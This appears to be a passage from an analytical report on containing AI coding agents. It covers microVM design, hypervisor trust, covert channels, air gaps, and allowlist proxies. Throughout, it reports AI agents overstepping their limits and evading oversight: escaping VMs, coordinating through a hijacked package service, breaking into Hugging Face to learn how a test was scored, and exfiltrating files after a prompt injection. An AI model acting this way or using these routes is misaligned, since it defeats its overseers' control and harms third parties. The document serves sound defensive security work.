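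### What a convenient microVM costs a developer

Network problems, setup and file sharing seem to bother sandbox users more than speed does. Of the 33 current and former users in an informal poll by Prasakis, eight had trouble with network connections, eight had to set up their tools and logins from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow or slowed their machine. The numbers are small, and some of these people used containers, but the complaints apply especially to virtual machines because a new one starts empty.

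SideKernel, which Prasakis described in October 2026, is a microVM for Macs designed to address these complaints. A developer runs one command in the project folder and gets a Linux machine with that folder already shared and Claude Code installed. SideKernel copies in the developer's Claude settings, and the developer can save newly installed packages for the next session. If the agent starts a test web server, the developer can open it in the Mac's browser without configuring anything. A proxy outside the machine adds the Claude login to the agent's requests, much as Claude Code's proxy does with access tokens.

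These conveniences reduce the isolation. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the shared folder, and because ports open automatically, a malicious agent can offer harmful services to programs on the Mac. Prasakis openly accepts both risks, arguing that a sandbox can't protect people who don't use it. That argument is reasonable when the concern is a careless or hijacked agent, but opening ports automatically is a questionable default against a hostile one.

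The network control is also cruder than the one in Claude Code's sandbox. A switch can block all outside traffic except to Claude's API. If the agent needs to download a library, the developer has to give it access to the whole internet, because SideKernel can't yet allow only the package registry.

Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM tools on 23 tests, each checking whether a tool had a useful feature. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three each passed 12. Prasakis wrote both the tests and one of the tools, and acknowledges the likely bias. Nobody has given SideKernel a formal security review, and the paper reports no start-up time, memory use or running speed. A Linux machine also can't test a native Mac application, however it is designed.

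### The dispute over hypervisors and kernels

Moving the boundary from a kernel to a hypervisor helps only if the hypervisor is more trustworthy than the kernel. Robert Goldberg, an early researcher on virtual machines, assumed in 1974 that a hypervisor would almost never fail because it would probably be a very small program. By 2005, hypervisors were spreading through industry, and two groups of researchers disagreed about whether their design justified their popularity.

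In *Are Virtual Machine Monitors Microkernels Done Right?*, Hand, Warfield and colleagues compared microkernels with Xen, a University of Cambridge hypervisor they had worked on. Microkernels are small kernels that leave jobs such as managing files to ordinary programs. They argued that some microkernels had come to depend on those programs. If the program that moved memory to disk failed, the kernel could be left waiting for it. Xen avoided this by giving each virtual machine a fixed share of memory to manage itself.

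Their second argument was that a new microkernel can't run existing software until somebody builds a layer that imitates an existing operating system, while a hypervisor runs the operating system itself, with all its applications. They also expected a small privileged core with narrow interfaces to make high confidence in a system's security feasible, and they thought hypervisors could share this advantage with microkernels.

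Heiser, Uhlig and LeVasseur replied within months in *Are Virtual-Machine Monitors Microkernels Done Right?*, agreeing that the two designs were closely related but rejecting nearly all the claimed differences. A microkernel can build almost everything on one operation, sending a message between programs, so it needs few security mechanisms. Heiser and colleagues listed ten kinds of operation that most hypervisors provide, each with its own checks and code.

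Heiser and colleagues' most serious objection was that Xen kept its device drivers in a privileged virtual machine that ran an ordinary operating system, and every disk or network operation had to pass through it. Such a "super-VM" brings back the bugs of a large operating system and can become a single point of failure. Hand and colleagues had written that Xen did not depend on a storage server in a virtual machine, since a crash there would affect only that server's clients. Heiser and colleagues answered that the same was true of a server on a good microkernel.

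Both groups were defending designs they had worked on. For containing agents, Hand and colleagues were right about what would be adopted, because an agent needs existing compilers and package managers more than it needs an elegant kernel. But Heiser and colleagues have the stronger argument about trust. Their objection applies even more to KVM than to Xen, because KVM is part of a full Linux kernel, where the host's drivers and file systems run with the same privileges as the hypervisor.

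In 2007, Theo de Raadt, the founder of the OpenBSD operating system, objected more bluntly that programmers who can't write an operating system without security holes won't suddenly manage to write a virtualization layer without them. Many programmers do work on both, such as the Linux developers who maintain KVM.

The objection is a good reason not to assume that a hypervisor is flawless, but it gives little indication of how many flaws to expect. If programmers make mistakes at the same rate everywhere, Firecracker's 50,000 lines should contain about a sixteenth as many mistakes as the 806,318 lines of kernel code in the tests by Anjali and colleagues. The real advantage is smaller because Firecracker still needs KVM and parts of the host kernel. However, an occupant that reaches the Firecracker process is still bound by the jailer's restrictions.

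Using seL4 as the hypervisor would answer de Raadt's objection more directly, because its proofs hold no matter who wrote the code. The proofs don't cover the programs that imitate devices for the guest, so some of the most exposed code would still depend on programmers being careful.

### The Trail of Bits test

In February 2026, *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* described the kind of flaw needed to escape from a microVM as "rare and highly prized". In August, Trail of Bits found that GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model with strong hacking abilities, could escape from an ordinary virtual machine.

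The firm concluded that defenders have to reassess their sandboxes and the other software that a capable agent interacts with. In the passage that Schneier quotes, the firm's researcher had expected the model to succeed, but considered how often and in what way it succeeded to be decisive. The passage singles out the display as a seemingly harmless feature that gives an agent more to exploit.

This is much stronger evidence about ordinary virtual machines than about isolation in general. A developer who installs a standard desktop virtual machine may get a display, sound, a shared clipboard and USB support without asking for any of them. Removing unused devices takes little effort and removes any flaws in their code. But InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided only some containment and that vulnerabilities remained, so even a machine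 with very few devices can have exploitable code beneath it.

A developer cannot remove devices that the agent needs for its work. An agent that tests a graphical application needs a display, although one simulated entirely inside the guest may be enough. An agent that trains models needs a graphics processor, which Firecracker cannot pass through to the guest. Larger alternatives such as Cloud Hypervisor can, but they expose more code to the agent.

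Faster patching, which InfoQ also recommends, is easier for cloud companies than for individuals. Hand and colleagues described how an operator can move a running virtual machine to another physical host, which lets them update the first host without stopping anyone's work. A developer with a laptop has to restart it to finish the update. Patches fix only the flaws that defenders know about, so an agent that finds a new one can use it until somebody notices.

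The remaining option is to use smaller hypervisors, which seems sensible but has little evidence behind it so far. Counting lines of code or permitted system calls is easy, but estimating how many flaws an able model would find in the remaining code is much harder. A new hypervisor may also be small partly because it is young, in which case few people will have tried to break it. Anthropic's advice to prefer software that has survived years of attacks can therefore conflict with the advice to choose the smallest design. Firecracker arguably meets both criteria, since it is small and has run customers' code at Amazon since 2018, though the attackers it has faced were mostly human.

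For the coding agent on the laptop, even an ordinary virtual machine without the SSH key is much safer than an unrestricted account. Most hijacked agents will look for a key they can read before they look for a flaw in a hypervisor. An agent trained to find such flaws is safer in a minimal virtual machine on a separate computer that holds no keys or other projects, so that an escape gains it very little.

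## What can still cross between separate machines, and what does an air gap add?

Even if the hypervisor has no flaws and the coding agent never leaves its virtual machine, the agent may still send information out. Virtual machines on one computer share a processor, and each can run slower or faster depending on what the others are doing, so the agent could signal to another virtual machine by varying how heavily it uses the processor. An air gap, which means having no network connection to the outside, removes many of the remaining routes, but somebody still has to bring work to the agent and take the results away.

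### The confinement problem

In his 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner. Access rules can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but they can't deny it the data it needs.

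Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. The program can store the data where the program's owner can read it later. It can hide data in a legitimate output, such as the bill for the service. Or it can use a covert channel. Lampson's example was the program's effect on system load, which other users can notice even though the program has broken no rule.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical. He proposed instead letting the customer determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels, and having the operating system enforce those choices, by slowing the program down if necessary. He expected this to take a lot of resources. A customer who could accept some leakage might instead limit how much a covert channel could carry, which would take fewer.

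An AI agent is in much the same position as Lampson's borrowed program. It needs access to the developer's code to fix a bug, but the developer can't be sure whom it is working for.

### Channels through shared hardware

A processor works faster when it can reuse data it has recently fetched, and a disk responds faster when nobody else is using it. The time one program takes therefore depends partly on what other programs have been doing. A hypervisor controls which memory each virtual machine can address, but it can't easily hide these timing differences. A proof about the software may not cover them either, and seL4's confidentiality proof leaves timing out.

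Such delays can leak information deliberately through a covert channel, as when one agent signals to another, or accidentally through a side channel. In 2018, researchers disclosed that the separation of memory inside most modern processors could fail in this way, letting one program infer another's data. Operating system developers and cloud companies introduced fixes, some of which slowed machines down.

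The surest countermeasure is to give each virtual machine its own physical computer, but a server with room for thousands of microVMs then holds only one. A less wasteful compromise is to share a computer only among virtual machines that are already allowed to communicate. An operator can also divide the hardware into fixed portions, give each virtual machine fixed time slots, or clear the processor's stored state between them. All of these measures waste capacity, because one virtual machine can't use what another leaves idle.

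Another option is to make timing harder to measure, by adding random delays or giving programs a less precise clock. Noise slows a channel but rarely closes it. If each bit arrives wrong with probability *e*, the most that a channel can reliably carry, as a fraction of its original rate, is:

1 + *e* log₂ *e* + (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

When a quarter of the bits arrive wrong, the result is about 0.19, so a message takes roughly five times as long. The channel carries nothing only when half the bits arrive wrong, because the receiver could then do just as well by guessing.

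### How much a slow channel can leak

Whether a slow channel matters depends on the size of the secret. The private part of a modern SSH key can be as short as 256 bits, which would take a little over four minutes to send at 1 bit per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and would take roughly 250,000 years at the same rate.

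| Secret | At 1 bit per second | At 100 bits per second | At 1 million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 4 minutes | 2.6 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 1 MB of source code | 93 days | 22 hours | 8 seconds |
| 1 TB of model weights | 250,000 years | 2,500 years | 93 days |

The US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, treated channels slower than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings and those faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth. By that standard, a channel that could leak the SSH key in minutes would be close to acceptable. Limiting bandwidth protects model weights very well because they are so large, but it does very little to protect something as small as a key. It is better to keep keys out of the environment, or to use ones that expire before a slow channel could leak them.

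Messages between agents are also short. An uncompressed sentence of 100 characters is 800 bits, which takes 13 minutes to send at 1 bit per second, and a signal to begin could be a single bit. Agents may look for such channels without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports rare cases during training in which agents without any communication tool found side channels to collaborate through. OpenAI believes the habit spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

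### Degrees of disconnection

People use "offline" and "air-gapped" loosely. OpenAI's earlier security post, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" that understates the compromises inherently connected systems require. This section distinguishes three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the occupant loses | What still has to cross |
|---|---|---|
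| Blocked egress | Connections to everything outside a short list | Traffic to the listed services |
| Offline copy of online services | The live services themselves | New material for the copy; often logs, measurements and logins |
| Separate hardware with no link | Every network route out | Updates and files carried in, results carried out, and the people who carry them |

For the coding agent, blocked egress could mean a virtual machine that can reach only the package registry and the model API. With an offline copy, the developer also downloads the project's libraries in advance, and the agent can't use a missing library until somebody adds it.

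An air gap demands much more of the developer. The agent gets its own computer with no network connection, so the model has to run there too, which rules out any model offered only as an online service. The developer has to bring in security updates, libraries and the project itself on removable drives, and take the finished fix out the same way. Security updates will probably arrive late, which is a bigger problem here than on most disconnected machines because the likely attacker is the agent, which is already running on the computer.

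Air gaps have failed before. The Stuxnet worm got into Iran's disconnected uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a removable drive, and damaged centrifuges. Researchers, notably Mordechai Guri at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, have also shown that malicious software can send data from a disconnected computer through sound, light or radio emissions. Many of these channels are slow, and the receiver usually has to be nearby, so distance and shielding help. To use one, an outside attacker must first get software onto the disconnected machine, whereas a hostile agent is already running on it.

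An air gap around a whole data centre still leaves the agents inside sharing hardware. It would keep them from reaching the internet but not from coordinating with one another.

Even so, calls for air gaps increased after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes a true air gap as dedicated equipment with no physical connection to the internet or to other computer systems. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore". The people quoted work for companies that sell security products and services, so they have an interest in stronger measures. But their reasoning is sound for tests of hacking ability, because a model told to find weaknesses may well find some in the network controls around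 it.

### OpenAI's offline web

OpenAI chose the middle arrangement after another escape. On 20 September 2026, an internal research model got limited access to the live internet through a misconfigured service for looking up website addresses. The model wasn't taking part in a security test. *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the model had been asked to identify a person from biographical clues and had found nothing with the search tool it was given. It then sent the clues to an outside chatbot, but still failed to identify the person.

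DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the first unauthorised connection. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed, which probably explains much of the delay. Even a channel of 1 bit per second could carry 9,000 bits in two and a half hours, enough for 35 keys of 256 bits.

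*OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. On 23 October, OpenAI described its new arrangements in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The company saves and indexes large numbers of real web pages, and its models practise searching and browsing on this stored copy. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. 虎嗅网 reports that all reinforcement learning for OpenAI's frontier models now uses these stored pages.

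Code runs in a restricted container inside a microVM, so the design uses both restriction and isolation. Firewalls and account permissions around the physical servers are meant to stop a model that has escaped its virtual machine. A separate monitoring system looks for unauthorised activity and can pause a run so researchers can step in.

Cutting AI training off from the internet, as OpenAI has done, is a large step for the industry. *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026), an article on a Czech technology site, cites a TechCrunch report that people at AI laboratories had recently called disconnection almost unworkable. Anthropic has similarly turned off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Kitson.

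The system is still not air-gapped. A Hacker News reader asked why OpenAI didn't simply unplug the network cable. The company says it needs some outside connections to collect measurements, keep logs and manage logins, so it can't yet cut the system off completely.

That answer reasonably describes how the company's systems work today, but it is less convincing as a permanent limit. Governments run classified networks that keep their own logs and manage their own logins. OpenAI could presumably do the same with enough equipment and on-site staff, though rebuilding the supporting services for a huge training cluster would be slow and expensive. Cutting the monitoring connections without replacing them would be worse than leaving them in place, because nobody outside would notice an escape.

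A data diode, a hardware link that passes data in only one direction, is a possible compromise. An outward link lets staff read the logs without sending anything back to the agent, but a hostile agent might hide secrets in those logs. An inward link can deliver updates without letting anything leave, but it could also deliver an attacker's instructions. The right direction depends on whether the operator is more worried about theft or outside influence.

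### The containment tests

OpenAI also instructed teams of its strongest models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, to test the new environment by trying to reach the live internet, cross internal boundaries and communicate between isolated machines. The models used hundreds of billions of tokens in the attempt.

The agents succeeded at all three. Some escaped from microVMs and ran code on the physical hosts. Agents found flaws in almost every remaining service that had a limited outside connection, and one used a permitted connection to contact an outside address. Others passed test secrets between virtual machines that ran on the same physical computer but had no network connection and no file they could both write to. DIGIT notes that most of the hidden channels were slow and would be hard to exploit in practice.

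The testers had considerable help. OpenAI gave some of them source code, configuration details and documents about known flaws. In one set of tests, the agents started with full control of a host in a copy of the environment built for testing, as if they had already broken the sandbox and avoided the monitoring. In most of the communication tests, researchers suggested where to look for a channel or how to encode a message.

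Readers disagreed about whether this was fair. A Hacker News commenter quoted by 虎嗅网 complained that OpenAI had supplied all the tools and was now pretending to be surprised. Another replied that a test of a defence should favour the attacker.

The reply is right about the purpose of the tests. Each layer is supposed to hold after the one before it has failed, and the only way to check the outer firewall is to start the attacker just inside it. But this makes the results weak evidence of how likely an agent is to get through every layer without help. Estimating that would require a test in which the agents started from an ordinary task with no hints, and OpenAI would have to publish the number of failed attempts as well as successes. The escape on 20 September is better evidence because the model had no help and was not told to escape, but it happened before the repairs.

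OpenAI sent fixes to the developers of the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. It also began to monitor for covert communication. Kitson reports that OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get round the controls, but admits that stronger models may find weaknesses nobody knows about. The first claim is easiest to check for attempts that OpenAI set up itself, because it knows they happened. An attempt that monitoring missed in ordinary training would go uncounted.

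### What offline training costs

Training on a stored copy of the web is less realistic than training on the live web. A model can learn to find and read information from saved pages, but they don't process orders, check passwords or change between visits. A model trained only on saved pages may be worse at noticing that a price has gone up or that a site no longer works. Some models might also learn to tell the copy from the live web and behave differently in each, which would make their good behaviour in training less informative.

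Simulated sites can recover part of this. WebArena, a research project, lets researchers run a working shop, forum, content manager and software development site on their own machines. If the task is to create a code project, the test can check afterwards whether the project exists. But every simulated site takes work to build, and no collection will have the variety of the real web.

Disconnecting the agent also helps researchers. Every run uses the same pages, which makes results easier to compare. Researchers can remove published answers to the test questions and search the copy for planted instructions, neither of which is possible on the live web.

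The demand for realism is strongest in tests of hacking ability, which are also the most dangerous to run online. In an evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models live internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. The instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were not. OpenAI reports that the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models. A stored library of hacking tools would have provided much of the realism at far less risk, although models might then have lacked tools a human attacker could have found.

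### The answer is also a channel

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "Oracle AI", a sealed system that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Physical barriers can stop it from acting directly, but people read its answers and act on them. An answer can persuade or mislead them, or contain a plan whose harmful part they don't recognise.

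The agent's answer is what Lampson calls a legitimate channel, like the bill. It can also carry far more data than a covert channel. A 10 KB code change can hold 80,000 bits, enough for more than 300 keys of 256 bits each. A covert channel of 1 bit per second would need 22 hours to carry as much. If the developer publishes the change in an open-source project, anyone can read whatever the agent has hidden in it. A code change is also a program, which the developer will probably run on a connected computer. An air gap around the agent can't contain that program once someone has carried it across.

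The reader is therefore part of the boundary, and the evidence on how reliable readers are is discouraging. In 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations and persuaded both opponents to let him out. These were only two games, and the players never published the transcripts. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts is better evidence because it was far larger. Most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, but they were mostly inattentive, and nobody had tried to persuade them.

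*The AGI Containment Problem*, a 2016 paper by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, considers how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A careful team would test such a system before using it, but the tests themselves might be unsafe, because the system could have reasons to tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet or talk its operators into something dangerous. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a container in which researchers could test a system safely and reliably without knowing its abilities or motives. The incidents of 2026 closely resemble tampering with the test environment, though the models involved seem to have been trying to complete their tasks.

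### Is a sealed system any use?

A common objection to isolation is that a completely sealed AI is useless, because its owner gets no output from it. Letting any output through means the system is no longer completely sealed, and competitors with fewer restrictions will get more from their own models.

The objection is correct about complete sealing, but some uses of an AI require much less information from it than others. A safety test with 1,000 questions, each marked right or wrong, produces at most 1,000 bits, and researchers may need only the total. In a later paper, *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers. A choice among *N* answers carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a list of 16 allows at most 4 bits, too few for a key or a persuasive speech. The people who write the list still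 have to make sure every answer on it would be safe to act on.

Some longer answers are safe to use because a machine can check them. For example, a small proof checker can check whether an air-gapped model's proof is valid and pass on only a yes or no. That single bit could be very useful if the statement is important, although mathematicians would also want to read the proof.

Sealing can also be temporary. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes as the main safeguard during research. The main safeguards become alignment tests and close monitoring when the company begins to use a model internally, and protections against misuse when it releases the model. Strict containment is most valuable during training, because developers know least about the model then, and customers also lose least by it at that stage.

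None of these replies helps a developer fix a bug. The coding agent is useful because it can read a whole project and produce long, detailed changes that nobody could have listed in advance. An air gap would still protect the company's servers from the agent while it worked, which may be worth the trouble for a model that nobody has tested. For everyday use, most developers will find that carrying every library and change across by hand takes more work than the agent saves.

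## What happens at the openings that both approaches must leave?

A developer who doesn't air-gap a coding agent has to leave it connections for reaching its model, installing libraries and returning its work. Some tasks also require the agent to log in to an account. Restriction and isolation both leave openings for these connections. A perfect boundary would stop anything from getting out any other way, but what happens at an opening depends on the service behind it.

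### What lies behind each opening

A package proxy is an internal server that fetches libraries from public registries for machines that aren't allowed to contact those registries directly. A connector is software that links an agent to another service, such as email or a database.

| Opening | Why the agent needs it | What else it may allow |
|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | To install libraries | Storing files; making requests to the internet |
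| Model API | To reach its model | Uploading files; searching the web |
| Shared folder | To read the project and return the fix | Planting files that other programs will open or run |
| Credentials | To log in to services | Use by anyone who obtains a copy |
| Connectors | To work with email, calendars and databases | Reading strangers' text; changing other people's data |

Rushby's proof for a separation kernel has the same limit, since it rules out extra channels between components but doesn't cover what travels along the permitted ones. Likewise, a hypervisor can't distinguish a request that installs a library from one that uploads the developer's code when both use a permitted connection.

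Even the model API can be a way out. CoSAI (2026) describes tests in which a sandbox allowed connections only to the API, but models still reached other websites because the service behind the API could fetch web pages. One remedy is to send the agent's model requests to a developer-controlled server that offers only the functions the agent needs.

Connectors are hard to check because their contents change. Anthropic points out that a connector can pass every test for malicious code and still bring in a document with planted instructions. A connector hosted by someone else can also change its behaviour after the developer has approved it. If the agent follows planted instructions to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

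Shared folders also create risks outside the sandbox. Pillar Security found that files written inside the sandboxes of four popular coding agents could later run as commands outside them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

### How a package service became a message board

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began at a package proxy. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a research environment in which each training or evaluation run had its own container, with separate controls on its network access. The containers got packages from this proxy, an internal service running the commercial product Artifactory, so they didn't have to contact public registries. Many runs logged in to the proxy with the same credential.

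On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the package service asking for a copy. The next day, other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. The shared credential already let them write to the service and read what others had written, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

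| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the package service | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | Received a security alert; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
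| 4–6 July | Sent so much traffic that the service failed | Investigated, rebuilt the service and withdrew the shared credential |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Received another alert, stopped the evaluation and connected it to Hugging Face |

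At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They got in by combining login credentials that users had exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They also used a stranger's account on a storage service and a program that another company's customer was running in the cloud. OpenAI reports that none of this affected its own customers' data.

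The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

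### The assumptions that failed

The package service was a complex program with storage, administrator functions and its own internet connection, but OpenAI's design treated it as a passive source of packages. The agents used all three features. When the service made outside requests for agents that weren't allowed to make them, it acted as a confused deputy.

On 9 July, an agent broke through the inner boundary by taking control of the virtual machine around its container. It then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls, which formed the outer boundary, blocked it. The agent got out through the package service, an opening in that outer boundary.

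The design also assumed that separate runs were independent. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the second message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. The attackers divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

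When agents share what they find, one agent's way out becomes available to the others. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a particular way out. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, whether or not they can communicate. But the expected number of agents with a way out rises from 1.2 if they can't communicate to about 840 (70% of 1,200) if they all read the same message board. Agents that communicate can also combine partial discoveries that would be useless alone, which this calculation leaves out.

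The runs were also not independent over time. Rebuilding the service wiped the old message board, but some of the agents in the July test had been trained while it existed, and they had a new one within about a day of the restart. The new board needed only the permissions for installing packages, so withdrawing the shared credential did not remove the shared store. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

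The third assumption was that an alert would lead staff to stop the evaluation. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the alert to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, which probably made the alert easier to dismiss. An outage a week later finally prompted a full investigation, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of that response didn't understand how significant the message board was.

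OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts and now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the alert is false, but the pause also has to work, and the company's kill switch failed when a model escaped in September.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident whose course it already knew. The monitoring system may also be a target. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

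Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, companies found that their usual security software couldn't detect activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Ordinary failure or a new kind of occupant?

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a classic failure of isolation, in which every agent could reach one shared component that had internet access. Developers of modern browsers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox, so they build in further defences for when that happens. Horatau argues that much of what OpenAI presents as the models' ability came from the combination of the models and a badly designed environment.

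Green also criticizes OpenAI's response. Staff saw the message board in late May and did nothing, and after the July outage the company rebuilt the service without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July, agents used a recently published kernel flaw to take over the underlying machine. A coalition of 15 states also believes the model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

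OpenAI accepts that it missed early signals, but describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorisation. It believes defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. Cotra goes further in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), calling focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". Cotra says agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if their motives haven't changed.

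After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found similar incidents that neither it nor the affected organisations had noticed, according to CoSAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the research organisation METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

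Lapses in ordinary security practice best explain the early stages of the incident. Separate credentials, a store that agents couldn't write to, or a decision to stop the runs in May or June might each have interrupted it, and none of these required new research. But Horatau also says that most mid-sized organisations would recognise the same weaknesses in their own systems. Those organisations mostly avoid harm because ordinary build programs don't search a package proxy for unknown flaws or leave each other notes. The presence of agents was new, and it made a common shortcut far more dangerous.

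OpenAI has an interest in emphasising the novelty, because weak defences look more excusable against an unprecedented opponent. This makes the independent evidence of coordination valuable. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis, set the period they could examine, and could redact their report.

Changing the agents' behaviour would help a great deal. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would leave seven. One of them could still share a way out with the others, so the openings need protection even if most agents behave well.

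### The approved address at Anthropic

Claude Cowork avoided several mistakes in OpenAI's design. It ran code in a virtual machine, kept the user's credentials outside and allowed connections only to approved addresses. The approved addresses had to include Anthropic's API, because the product couldn't work without it.

In a case that an outside party reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The sandbox "worked perfectly", in Anthropic's words, but the network proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

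Anthropic had thought of its allowlist, the list of approved addresses, as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a grant of every function available at that address. It had approved the address of its own API so that a model could answer questions, but this also approved the API's file storage, which any customer could use, including the attacker.

How much a network rule grants therefore depends on what it checks.

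| What the rule checks | What it blocks | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Port number | Traffic on other ports | Nearly every website |
| Address | Other websites | Every function at that address, through anyone's account |
| Address and account | Other people's accounts | Every function the user's account may use |
| Address, account, function and resource | Most actions the task doesn't need | Misuse of the actions it does need |

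The developer with the coding agent faces the same problem when approving a package registry, because public registries accept packages as well as supplying them. CoSAI lists an incident in which an Anthropic model published a credential-stealing package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and the package ran on 15 systems within an hour. Approving a code-sharing site by address alone is even riskier, since almost anyone can open an account there and receive files.

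Anthropic's repair moves Cowork from the second row of the table to the third. Each virtual machine has its own session token, a temporary credential that identifies that session. A new proxy inspects requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry this token, so it rejects requests that use a key from a malicious file. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

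This deals well with a hijacked agent but is weaker against a hostile one, because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine. An agent that took over the guest kernel could probably tamper with anything else in the virtual machine, including the proxy. A check on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, would be harder to reach and could still identify which virtual machine sent the request.

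### Four remedies

The remedies that engineers propose most often would have affected the two cases quite differently.

| Remedy | Approach | OpenAI's package service | Anthropic's approved address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep credentials outside | Isolation | Agents could still have exchanged notes | Already in place, but the attacker supplied a key |
| Use a narrow broker | Restriction | Could have refused notes and unapproved requests | Could have refused the upload |
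| Share no writable state | Isolation | Would have prevented the message board but not the route to the internet | No effect |
| Tie authority to a person and a task | Restriction | Would have made each run easier to trace and cut off | The basis of the repair |

### Keeping credentials outside

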